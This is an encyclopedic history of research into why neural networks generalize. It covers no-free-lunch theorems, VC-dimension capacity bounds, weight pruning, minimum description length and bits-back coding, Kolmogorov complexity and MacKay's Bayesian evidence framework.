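# History of the search for the inductive bias of neural networks

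## What an inductive bias is and why learning needs one

The inductive bias of a neural network is whatever leads its training to one function rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. A typical network can reproduce its training data in countless ways, many of which give worthless answers on new data, yet training usually ends at a function that predicts well. Researchers have proposed several explanations since the late 1980s. Training may favour functions with short descriptions, or functions to which a Bayesian statistician would assign high probability. It may favour small weights, solutions that lie on the training algorithm's path, or solutions that barely change when the weights do. Or functions that predict well may account for most of the weight settings that fit the training data. As of 2026, researchers still disagree about how much each of these explains.

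### Networks and training

A feed-forward network turns a list of numbers $x$, such as the colour values of an image's pixels, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, adds an offset to each result, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice for that function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With one hidden layer, that is, one layer between input and output, the network computes

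$$f_\theta(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and $\theta$ stands for all the entries of $W_1, b_1, W_2$ and $b_2$ together. These entries are the network's weights. (Engineers call the offsets $b$ "biases", which has nothing to do with inductive bias.) The architecture fixes how many layers there are and how wide each one is, and training sets the weights. In a classifier the output is a score for each possible label, and the highest score wins.

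Training begins with random weights and $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$. The training loss is the average penalty for wrong answers on these examples,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ could be, say, the squared difference between the output and the label. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. It computes the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest and moves a little way in the opposite direction: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$, with step size $\eta$. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step. This is far cheaper, and it makes the path noisy.

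A low training loss is useful only as a means to low error on new examples. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 of them and hold back the other 10,000 for testing. The test error is the share of mistakes on the held-back photographs. It estimates the true risk, the probability of a mistake on a fresh example from the same source. The generalization gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. A program that memorized the 50,000 training photographs and answered "cat" to everything else would have no training error and a gap of about 90 percentage points.

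### Why data alone never settle a prediction

Suppose the inputs are strings of three bits and the label is 0 or 1. There are eight inputs, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible functions. In the training data, 000, 001 and 010 have the label 0, while 011 and 101 have the label 1. Several rules that a person might think of fit these data perfectly but disagree on the other three inputs.

| Rule | 100 | 110 | 111 |
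|---|---|---|---|
| At least two bits are 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly two bits are 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The last bit is 1, and so is at least one other | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| As a binary number, the input is at least 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of the 256 functions fit the five labels, one for each way of labelling the three unseen inputs. On any one of those inputs, four of the eight give 0 and four give 1, so the data give no reason to prefer either answer. Whatever the learner predicts for the three inputs, it gets all of them right for one of the eight functions, makes one mistake for three functions, makes two mistakes for another three, and gets all of them wrong for the last. Its average error rate over the eight functions is one half, the same as random guessing.

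The same count works for functions from any number $n$ of inputs to any number $k$ of labels. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that $m$ labelled inputs leave $k^{n-m}$ candidates, which split evenly among the $k$ possible labels at every unseen input. So after any amount of data, a Bayesian who started with equal belief in every function still gives each label probability $1/k$ at every unseen input.

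In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell concluded that a learner that treats every function consistent with its data alike has no grounds for any prediction beyond that data, so a learner that does generalize must have some further basis for choosing. He called this basis bias, and defined it as any ground for preferring one generalization "other than strict consistency with the instances". *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) quotes this definition and illustrates it with toy blocks. A learner sees that a small blue cube is stable on a table and that a small red sphere rolls off. Either colour or shape could explain both observations. A learner biased towards colour will wrongly expect a blue sphere to stay put, while one biased towards shape will correctly expect it to roll off.

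David Wolpert turned the counting argument into a general theorem about learning algorithms. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that for any two algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many target functions on which the first has lower error outside the training set as there are on which the second does. This holds even when one algorithm is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-out data, and the other chooses the method that does worst. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems.

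How much this proves depends on what "as many" means, and critics challenged that phrase at once. Counting all targets equally amounts to assuming that the label of each unseen input is decided by a coin flip. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) reviews the dispute and agrees with the critics that nothing can be learned under this assumption, so it is no surprise that all algorithms perform equally well. Wolpert had replied that anyone using an algorithm must show that the real distribution of problems favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must first justify assuming a uniform distribution. Wolpert also said he was not suggesting that algorithms do equally well in practice. A weaker result avoids the dispute because it does not average over targets. For every algorithm that maps data to predictions, there is a problem on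 which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. No algorithm therefore does well on every problem, and its inductive bias determines which ones it does well on.

A learner can get its bias from earlier learning, but that earlier learning needed a bias too. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. In an infinite population, every function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs is equally common, and a creature survives each day only if its function gives the correct output for that day's input. After three days, all the survivors are right about the three inputs so far. On the fourth day, when the input is new, only one in nineteen survives, the same fraction as on the first day. Selection improves the odds only if the right kind of function was already more common in the starting population.

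A neural network can therefore generalize well only if its training favors some functions over others and this preference suits the data. An explanation of why it generalizes has to account for both the preference and its fit to the data.

### Restrictions and preferences

A bias can be a restriction bias, which limits the functions the learner may consider, or a preference bias, which excludes no functions but ranks those that fit the data. Gordon and desJardins make nearly the same distinction, using the older names representational and procedural bias.

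Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, show a restriction at work. They apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so the response to a pattern moves with the pattern. The designer has ruled out functions that treat one corner of the image by different rules from another. A designer could also start from a network without this constraint and add a penalty for departing from it, which would turn the restriction into a preference. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the second approach is usually the better one, and gives a simple case in polynomials. Instead of allowing only straight lines or parabolas, allow a polynomial of high order $J$ and minimize

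$$\text{misfit to the data} + \sum_{j=0}^{J} \gamma^{j} w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. High powers cost more than low ones. If the points lie on a line, the cheapest good fit is close to that line, and if they need a more complicated curve, the polynomial can still supply it. Wilson compared a polynomial of order 15 with such a penalty against plain polynomials of orders 2 and 15, on three problems and with varying amounts of data. The penalized one did as well as the better of the other two or beat both.

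The penalty in this example is explicit regularization, a term or constraint that someone adds on purpose to trade fit for simplicity. The usual form for neural networks is weight decay, which in its basic version adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the training loss, where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the length of the vector of weights and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the term penalizes large weights. Implicit regularization, or implicit bias, is a preference that comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the loss. When many settings of the weights reach zero loss, the loss alone doesn't determine which one training finds. The starting weights, the step size and the noise from the random batches can all affect the result.

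Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods require the user to supply a class of functions as well as data, so the bias is explicit. Someone who trains a neural network also chooses an architecture, but if that architecture can fit the data in a great many ways, the function it learns depends mostly on a preference that the specification doesn't state, so researchers have to look for it.

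### Capacity and the classical account

The classical theory of learning, which goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970, deals mainly with restricting the set of functions a learner can choose from. If a function is fixed before anyone sees the data, its training error over enough independent examples will be close to its true risk. This does not hold in general for a function chosen by training, because training uses the data to choose, and among enough candidates some will match the sample by luck.

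A class of functions has uniform convergence if, on a large enough sample, training error and true risk are very probably close for every function in the class at once. They are then close for whichever function training selects. For a finite class of $M$ functions and a sample of $n$ examples, the gap is at most $\sqrt{\ln(2M/\delta)/2n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This bound grows with the size of the class and shrinks with more examples.

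Networks with real-valued weights compute infinitely many functions, so theorists count labellings instead. A class shatters a set of points if its functions can produce every possible assignment of two labels to them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane can produce all eight labellings of a triangle's corners but cannot shatter any set of four points, so their VC dimension is three. VC dimension is the standard measure of capacity, meaning how flexibly a class can fit arbitrary labels. A class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension $d$ is finite, and the bound on the gap between training error and true error then shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The class of all functions on an infinite domain has no finite VC dimension, and *Statistical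 learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) derives the textbook form of the no-free-lunch theorem from that fact. Capacity need not follow the number of parameters. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites Vapnik's example of the sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

A small class protects only against overfitting, where the training error makes a function look better than it is. The class may still contain no function that fits the data. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap around after 18. The data are $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and the obvious guess is $f(x)=x$, which belongs to the class of 361 linear functions. The cubic $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ also fits, and it belongs to the class of 361 cubics that share its two leading terms. The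 theory gives both classes the same guarantee, so it provides no reason to prefer the linear one, and a person who prefers it is supplying their own bias.

Eric Baum and David Haussler brought this theory to neural networks in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (1989), where they asked how large a network a given set of examples can support. They studied networks of threshold units, which output $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which side of a boundary their input falls. One such unit can split $n$ points in only a limited number of ways. By multiplying these numbers across the units, they found that a network with $N$ units and $W$ weights can produce at most $(eNn/W)^W$ labellings of $n$ points. For large $n$, this is far fewer than the $2^n$ possible labellings, and it follows that the VC dimension is at most $2W\log_2(eN)$. For a lower bound, they showed that large networks with one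 hidden layer can shatter roughly as many points as they have weights.

These bounds translate into numbers of examples. Suppose the aim is an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on new data. If the network has at least

$$n = \frac{32W}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{32N}{\varepsilon}$$

examples and gets all but a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of them right, then it will almost certainly meet the aim. In the other direction, with fewer than about $W/\varepsilon$ examples every learning algorithm has some chance of failing on some distribution that the network could have represented perfectly. Dropping constants and logarithms, Baum and Haussler arrived at a rule: the number of examples should be about the number of weights divided by the error one will tolerate. For 90% accuracy that means ten examples per weight, which the engineer Bernard Widrow already recommended from experience.

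The rule requires far fewer examples than the theorem behind it. For a network with 100 inputs, ten hidden units and one output, which has 1,021 weights, 90% accuracy takes about 10,000 examples by the rule and about 2.7 million by the theorem. Baum and Haussler acknowledged that the constant 32 was surely too large, and their lower bound applies to the worst-case distribution, which real data may not resemble. Their 1989 results also include a version of the theorem for networks in which training sets most weights to zero. In that version, the number of examples depends mainly on how many weights remain and only logarithmically on the size of the original network.

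*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with $W$ weights and $L$ layers lies between constant multiples of $WL\log(W/L)$ and $WL\log W$, so depth raises capacity well above the number of weights.

By the rule of ten, the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 would support a network of 5,000 weights, but the networks that do well on them commonly have millions. At that size the classical bound on the gap exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. This is consistent with the theory because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, finite capacity is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible distribution, but a class too rich for such a guarantee can still do well on the distributions that happen to suit it. It is also hard to defend the classical account by supposing that training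 reaches only a small part of the class, since ordinary networks can fit even random labels. With more weights than examples, the restriction leaves a vast number of perfect fits, good and bad, so learning also needs a preference among them. In 2014 Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues called this preference the "real inductive bias". We cannot tell from capacity alone what it is or why it should suit photographs or sentences.

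## Short descriptions of the weights

A learner that prefers some perfect fits to others needs a way to rank them. In the late 1980s, researchers usually proposed ranking them by simplicity. The psychologist David Rumelhart, who had helped make gradient descent practical for networks with hidden layers, proposed that the simplest and most robust network that accounts for the data will, on average, generalize best. His proposal left open how to measure a network's simplicity.

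### Fewer units and fewer weights

Weight decay, which penalizes each weight $w$ by $w^2$, was already in use. Hanson and Pratt (1988), in *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation*, objected that it shrinks large weights at the same rate as small ones, although the network may need the large ones. Rumelhart had suggested the penalty $w^2/(1+w^2)$ instead. It behaves like $w^2$ near zero but levels off at 1, so in effect it counts the weights far from zero. Hanson and Pratt applied penalties of this kind to the total absolute weight attached to each hidden unit, so that training could eliminate whole units.

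They tried this on recordings of one speaker saying the ten digits, with two training examples of each. Networks trained with the penalty used an average of 12 hidden units, compared with 17 without it, and recognized 65% of new recordings, a few percentage points more. But the penalties made training harder. On parity, where the network must determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones, as many as 75% of the runs failed to find a solution in the time allowed.

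An engineer can also train a network first and delete weights afterwards. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), worked out which weights to delete. At the end of training the slope of the loss is close to zero, so the effect of a small change depends on the curvature. If one ignores interactions between weights, setting the weight $u_k$ to zero raises the loss by about

$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2} h_{kk} u_k^2,$$

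where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. A large weight may therefore be expendable if the loss barely curves in its direction. From a network of 2,578 free parameters that read handwritten zip codes, they could delete about 60% and, after retraining, get almost the same error on both training and test data. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, took the interactions into account and found that optimal brain damage often removes the wrong weights.

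Le Cun and colleagues reported only a slight gain in accuracy from pruning, so their result is better evidence that most of the weights were redundant than that smaller networks generalize better. They also called the number of parameters an inexact measure of complexity. Counting parameters treats a weight that must be right to four decimal places the same as one that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They suggested the number of bits needed to describe the network as a better measure.

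### The sender and the receiver

Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a learner chooses the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting the bits that describe both the model and its errors. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to Ray Solomonoff in the early 1960s and the first learning algorithm based on it to Chris Wallace and David Boulton in 1968. Jorma Rissanen later formulated the idea as the MDL principle.

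In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp applied the minimum description length principle to neural networks by imagining a sender and a receiver. Both know the training inputs and the architecture, but only the sender knows the correct outputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and the difference between its output and the correct output for each example. The receiver runs the network and adds the differences to recover the correct outputs exactly. A more flexible network leaves smaller errors, but its weights take more bits to send.

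To count the bits, the two parties must agree on a code. If they expect a value with probability $p$, the best code for it takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose that they round every number to a fine tolerance $t$, expect the errors to follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and expect the weights to follow another with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus a squared term, so the total cost in nats is

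$$C = \sum_{c} \frac{(d_c - y_c)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \sum_{i} \frac{w_i^2}{2\sigma_w^2} + \text{constant},$$

where $d_c$ is the correct output for example $c$ and $y_c$ is the network's output. Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives the sum of squared errors plus $\lambda\sum_i w_i^2$, with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\sigma_w^2$. This is ordinary weight decay. Its strength, which engineers usually set by trial and error, is the ratio between the variance they expect in the errors and the variance they expect in the weights.

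A single Gaussian centred on zero describes the weights of many networks poorly. *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) replaced it with a mixture of several Gaussians whose centres, widths and proportions adapt during training. Values near the centre of a narrow Gaussian take few bits to describe, so the weights gather into clusters. The method became known as soft weight sharing, because the network learns during training which weights should be nearly equal, instead of having certain weights forced to be equal as in a convolutional network.

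Nowlan and Hinton tested it on a network that received ten random bits and a copy shifted one place to the left or right, and was trained to identify the direction of the shift. With 100 training examples, plain training got 67.3% of the test cases right. Weight elimination, a penalty much like Rumelhart's, got 89.8%, and a mixture of ten Gaussians got 97.1%. The final weights had no significant cluster at zero, so a preference for weights near zero was wrong for this problem. On a second problem, predicting the yearly number of sunspots, the mixture beat weight elimination by a smaller margin, with an error of 0.072 against 0.086. There the weights ended up close to a narrow and a broad Gaussian, both centred on zero, so the preference that helped differed between the two tasks, even though both networks were small.

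### Noisy weights and bits back

Coding with the single Gaussian or the mixture uses the same fine tolerance for every weight. Hinton and van Camp called this "a terrible waste of bits", since the predictions may hardly depend on the exact values of some weights. They therefore gave each weight a Gaussian distribution $Q$ instead of a single value, and trained both its mean and its spread. The sender and receiver agree on another Gaussian, $P$, for coding the weight. Hinton and van Camp called $P$ the prior and $Q$ the posterior.

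A vague weight looks more expensive to send than a precise one, because describing $Q$ takes two numbers. Hinton and van Camp showed that it is in fact cheaper, with what they named the "bits back" argument:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a precise value $w$ from $Q$.
2. The sender transmits $w$, rounded to the tolerance $t$, in the code based on $P$. This costs $-\log t - \log P(w)$.
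3. The sender transmits the errors that the network makes with the chosen weights, and the receiver recovers the correct outputs.
4. The receiver, who now has all the training data, runs the sender's learning algorithm and obtains the same $Q$.
5. From $Q$ and $w$ the receiver works out which random bits the sender used. They amount to $-\log t - \log Q(w)$.

Those bits could have carried some unrelated message, so the sender has delivered them for free and can subtract them from the bill. The tolerance $t$ cancels, which means that it can be as fine as one likes, and the net cost of the weight is $\log Q(w) - \log P(w)$. Averaged over the values that the sender might have picked, this is

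$$G(P,Q) = \int Q(w)\,\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\,dw,$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior.

*Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network* (Hinton and Zemel, 1996) gives a smaller example of the same trick. If two descriptions of the data are equally short, the sender can let the next bit of another message decide which one to use. The receiver learns that bit by seeing which description arrived, so describing the data takes one bit less. Hinton and Zemel also stress that the game is a way to derive a quantity that training can minimize, and that nobody needs to communicate anything. Honkela and Valpola credit the coding scheme to Wallace in 1990, and show that the total code length also gives a bound on the evidence, the probability that a Bayesian model assigns to the data.

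When $P$ and $Q$ are Gaussians with means $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$ and standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_q$, the cost is

$$G(P,Q) = \log\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_q} + \frac{\sigma_q^2 - \sigma_p^2 + (\mu_p-\mu_q)^2}{2\sigma_p^2}.$$

For a prior of width 1 and a weight whose mean lies 0.5 from the prior's, the formula gives $0.69 - 0.25$, or about 0.44 nats, if the weight has a spread of 0.5. If the spread is 0.01, it gives $4.61 - 0.37$, or about 4.2 nats. At spreads this small, each further decimal place of precision adds about 2.3 nats.

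Training minimizes the total description length of the weights plus the expected description length of the errors. A wider $Q$ shortens a weight's description but adds noise to the outputs, so training makes a weight precise only if doing so shortens the description of the errors by more than it lengthens the description of the weight. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994) used a related argument in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* to justify searching for regions of weight space where the loss stays almost constant.

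### The peptide experiment

Hinton and van Camp tried their method on a problem with very little data, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements of each. They trained on 105 molecules and tested on 420. Their network had four hidden units and 521 weights, and they used an adaptive mixture of five Gaussians as the prior. They measured relative error, which is the squared error on the test molecules divided by the squared error from always guessing the average.

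| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Network, no penalty | 0.967 |
| Network, ordinary weight decay | 0.317 |
| Network, noisy weights | 0.286 |
| Linear regression, no penalty | 35.6 |
| Linear regression, penalty tuned on the test data | 0.291 |

Without a penalty, the network was hardly better than guessing the average. Most of the improvement came from using any sensible penalty, and noisy weights beat weight decay by only a small margin, on only one data set. Weight decay also reached 0.291 when Hinton and van Camp tuned its strength on the test data, which they called cheating. They suspected that a network with such small weights was effectively linear.

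When they counted the full description length of the weights from the start, training quickly settled on a network whose weights were all equal and negative apart from the output offset, which it used to predict the average for every molecule. To avoid this, they counted only 5% of that length at first and raised the percentage in stages. Yet the network that always predicted the average, with a relative error of about 1, had the shortest total description of all the solutions they found. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the MDL principle or for their way of describing the weights.

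The result is less surprising given how little better predictions can shorten the description. With the best choice of $\sigma$, the code length of the errors is half the number of examples times the logarithm of the mean squared error, plus a constant. Even a tenfold cut in that error on 105 examples saves only about 121 nats, or 0.23 nats for each of the 521 weights. That is about half the code length of the vaguer weight in the example above. The problem may lie more in the code than in the principle. A linear formula with 129 numbers predicted about as well as the network, so a code that could exploit this near-linearity might have given a useful solution a much shorter description.

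### The shortest program

A Gaussian code gives small weights short descriptions and a mixture does the same for repeated weights, but neither shortens the description of a pattern such as weights that run 1, 2, 3 and so on. A computer program can express any such pattern. Many programs print a given object $x$, and theorists call the length of the shortest one the object's Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$. For a function $f$, $K(f)$ is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) explains that changing the programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. The constant is roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, because none can always tell whether a shorter program that is still running will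 ever stop.

In *Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld (1990) used Kolmogorov complexity to explain why networks fail to generalize. In their account, random information enters the network during learning and makes the function it computes more complex. In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997) argued that earlier measures of simplicity were less general than Kolmogorov complexity, and searched for short programs that print a network's weights. His search followed a method of Leonid Levin's that scores a program by its length plus the logarithm of its running time. Short programs get more time than long ones, and a program that never stops cannot block the search.

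Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020), in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, rebuilt two of Schmidhuber's experiments. In one, a single linear unit receives 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and must output how many of them are 1. The correct solution sets every weight to 1, but there are only three training examples. Gradient descent never changes a weight whose input is 0 in all three, so it has almost no chance of finding this solution. A search over programs that write the weights finds it at once. In a language of 13 instructions, a program of four numbers writes a 1 and jumps back to the start until all the weights are filled. Two programs of that length fit the three examples, and both produce weights that give the correct count for all other inputs. In the other experiment, the unit must add up the positions of the inputs that are 1, which requires weights that rise in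 equal steps. The search again finds the solution Schmidhuber reported.

These tasks suit the method because their solutions are very short in the chosen language. The number of candidate programs grows exponentially with length, and Piepenbrock and Brugman had to cut the machine's working memory from 1,000 cells to ten to keep the search manageable. Gradient descent scales much better, but it may not find the short description. Shaw and colleagues returned to noisy weights with an adaptive mixture of Gaussians, this time for transformers. They proved that, as the network grows, a suitable version of this objective compresses any data set about as well as Kolmogorov complexity allows. On an algorithmic task, their hand-built solution had a short description and generalized well, but standard training from random weights failed to find any such solution.

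Even weight decay has a closer connection to program length than its crude code suggests. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, which allows them to run any program, and that store each weight to a fixed precision $\delta$. Among all such networks that compute a function $f$, the smallest possible sum of squared weights satisfies

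$$\min \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\delta^2} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

meaning that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as $K(f)$ grows. The logarithm comes from the positions of the weights. In a network with $s$ nonzero weights, each value holds only a fixed number of bits, but stating where the weight sits takes about $\log_2 s$ bits, so the whole network can hold about $s\log_2 s$ bits of program. The theorem concerns the smallest network norm that exists, and training may stop far from it.

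### Whether simplicity has to be imposed

Researchers in this period all assumed that simplicity had to be imposed, by a penalty, by deleting weights or by searching through programs. They had some reason to assume this, as an example from Hanson and Pratt shows. In their problem, three straight cuts are enough to separate two classes of points. Plain gradient descent, starting with 16 hidden units, typically found a needlessly complicated solution, and the one they show used seven cuts.

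Yet one comparison in Nowlan and Hinton's shift experiment did not fit this assumption so well. They trained some networks with no penalty and used the error on a separate set of examples to decide when to stop. Accuracy on the test cases rose from 67.3% to 83.5%. In some settings, stopping gradient descent early has the same effect as a penalty on the squares of the weights, and Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, recovered that hidden penalty from the gradients of trained models. Someone still has to decide when to stop, but the preference for small weights comes from the path gradient descent takes.

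## Bayesian evidence and the Occam factor

Engineers in the 1980s used data held back from training to tune weight decay and early stopping. David MacKay, a physicist then finishing his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology, proposed calculating the right strength of weight decay from the training data alone. He took the method from Stephen Gull and John Skilling, who had used it to reconstruct images.

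### Two levels of inference

MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), separated two tasks. At the first level of inference, one assumes that a model $H$ is true and works out which weights $w$ are probable given the data $D$. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w \mid D,H) = \frac{P(D \mid w,H)\,P(w \mid H)}{P(D \mid H)}.$$

The prior $P(w \mid H)$ is the probability assigned to the weights before seeing the data. The likelihood $P(D \mid w,H)$ is the probability of the data given particular weights, and the left-hand side is the posterior. If the errors and weights are Gaussian, finding the most probable weights is again the same as training with weight decay, which minimizes $\beta E_D + \alpha E_W$. Here $E_D$ is half the sum of squared errors, $E_W$ is half the sum of squared weights, and $1/\beta$ and $1/\alpha$ are the variances assumed for the errors and the weights.

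The denominator $P(D \mid H)$ is the same for all weights, so it plays no part in fitting them. At the second level, where one compares models, it decides the outcome. The probability of a model given the data is proportional to $P(D \mid H)\,P(H)$, so someone with no prior reason to favour any of the models can rank them by

$$P(D \mid H) = \int P(D \mid w,H)\,P(w \mid H)\,dw.$$

MacKay called this quantity the evidence, and statisticians also call it the marginal likelihood. It is the probability that the model gives to the data, averaged over weights drawn from the prior. A model here includes its prior, so two networks with the same architecture but different rates of weight decay are different models.

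The Bayesian evidence already penalizes complexity, because the probabilities that a model assigns to all possible data sets must sum to one. A flexible model spreads its probability over many data sets, so each gets little. A rigid model that fits the observed data gives that data set a higher probability.

### The Occam factor

For a model with one weight, suppose the posterior has a single peak at $w_{\text{MP}}$, with width $\Delta w$. The integral is then roughly the height of the peak times its width. If the prior is uniform over an interval of width $\Delta_0 w$, its density is $1/\Delta_0 w$, and

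$$P(D \mid H) \approx \underbrace{P(D \mid w_{\text{MP}},H)}_{\text{best-fit likelihood}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\Delta w}{\Delta_0 w}}_{\text{Occam factor}}.$$

The Occam factor, which Gull named after Occam's razor, is the fraction of the prior range that remains plausible after seeing the data. If the prior has width 10 and the posterior has width 0.1, the factor is 0.01, as if the model had consisted of a hundred smaller models and the data had ruled out 99 of them. The model's evidence is then 0.01 times its best-fit likelihood. A rival model with no free parameter has no Occam factor, so its evidence equals its likelihood. If that likelihood is 0.05 times the flexible model's best-fit likelihood, the rival has five times as much evidence even though it fits the data less well.

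The size of the penalty depends on how precisely the weight must be set to fit the data. If the posterior had width 5 instead of 0.1, the Occam factor would be 0.5, and the evidence would favor the flexible model by a factor of ten. Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights use the same tradeoff between precision and fit. MacKay pointed out that the logarithm of the evidence gives the length of the shortest possible message encoding the data, but he saw no advantage in working with description lengths and recommended approximating the evidence directly.

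Ranking models by evidence alone can favor a hypothesis made up to fit the data. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had imagined a "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which predicts exactly the data set that occurred and therefore has enormous evidence. MacKay replied that it belongs to an immense class of similar hypotheses, one for each possible data set, so each should have a tiny prior probability. Comparing models by evidence alone is therefore fair only if someone had reason to consider them before seeing the data.

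With $k$ weights and a Gaussian posterior, the Occam factor becomes

$$P(w_{\text{MP}} \mid H)\,(2\pi)^{k/2}\,(\det A)^{-1/2}, \qquad A = -\nabla\nabla \log P(w \mid D,H).$$

The matrix $A$ is the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the negative log posterior at the posterior's peak. Higher curvature in a direction makes the posterior narrower in that direction and the Occam factor smaller.

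The same curvatures show how many weights the data really determine. Choose coordinates in which the prior is equally wide in every direction, and let $\lambda_a$ be the curvature of the data term $\beta E_D$ along direction $a$. The effective number of parameters is

$$\gamma = \sum_{a=1}^{k} \frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_a + \alpha}.$$

A direction adds nearly 1 to the count if the data constrain it much more tightly than the prior does, and nearly 0 if most of the constraint comes from the prior. With $\alpha = 1$ and four directions of curvature 1,000, 10, 1 and 0.01, the terms are 1.00, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.01, so the four weights count as about 2.4 parameters.

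At the most probable $\alpha$, the sum of squared weights equals $\gamma/\alpha$. A training program can therefore alternate between updating the weights and recalculating $\alpha$, the strength of the weight decay, without held-out data for either step.

### The test on a hundred networks

In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (1991), MacKay computed the evidence for a hundred networks of varying complexity, all trained on the same interpolation problem. The networks with the lowest training error did not have the lowest test error. The evidence was a much better guide to test error, and he called the correlation between the two "extremely good". The correlation became much poorer when he forced all the weights to decay at the same rate instead of giving each group of weights its own rate.

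MacKay blamed the bad correlation between the evidence and generalization on the decay scheme, since a single decay rate is a poor prior. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), he claimed a good correlation only for models well matched to the problem, and he considered it a merit of the approach that it helps to detect poor assumptions. It may do so, but the claim is hard to refute because any bad correlation can be blamed on the prior. Detecting a bad correlation also requires the test data that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

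He was candid about what was missing. The evidence measures how probable a model is, whereas an engineer wants to know how well it will generalize, and MacKay wrote that no theory yet connected the two. He did have a hint of one. Under certain assumptions about the curvatures, the negative log evidence for $N$ examples grows like

$$\beta E_D + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\gamma \log(N/\gamma) + \gamma\big).$$

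Isabelle Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues had fitted an expression of the same form to the generalization error of classifiers, and Guyon told MacKay that their measured constants were close to his. In 1993, Thodberg, at the Danish Meat Research Institute, provided independent support in *Bayesian Backprop in Action*. He applied the framework to spectroscopy and found that the networks with the highest evidence generalized well.

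### Where the Gaussian approximation fails

MacKay's formula approximates the posterior as a Gaussian peak. This is exact for a model that is linear in its weights, such as a polynomial with Gaussian noise. But a neural network computes the same function when two of its hidden units are exchanged, so a network with $h$ hidden units has up to $h!$ copies of each solution. MacKay allowed for such copies by multiplying the evidence by their number.

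Continuous families of equivalent weights are a bigger problem. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and offset going into a hidden unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's output unchanged. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. The loss is constant along these directions, so its curvature there is zero. Where several such families meet, the loss isn't shaped like a quadratic bowl even close to the minimum, no matter how much data there is.

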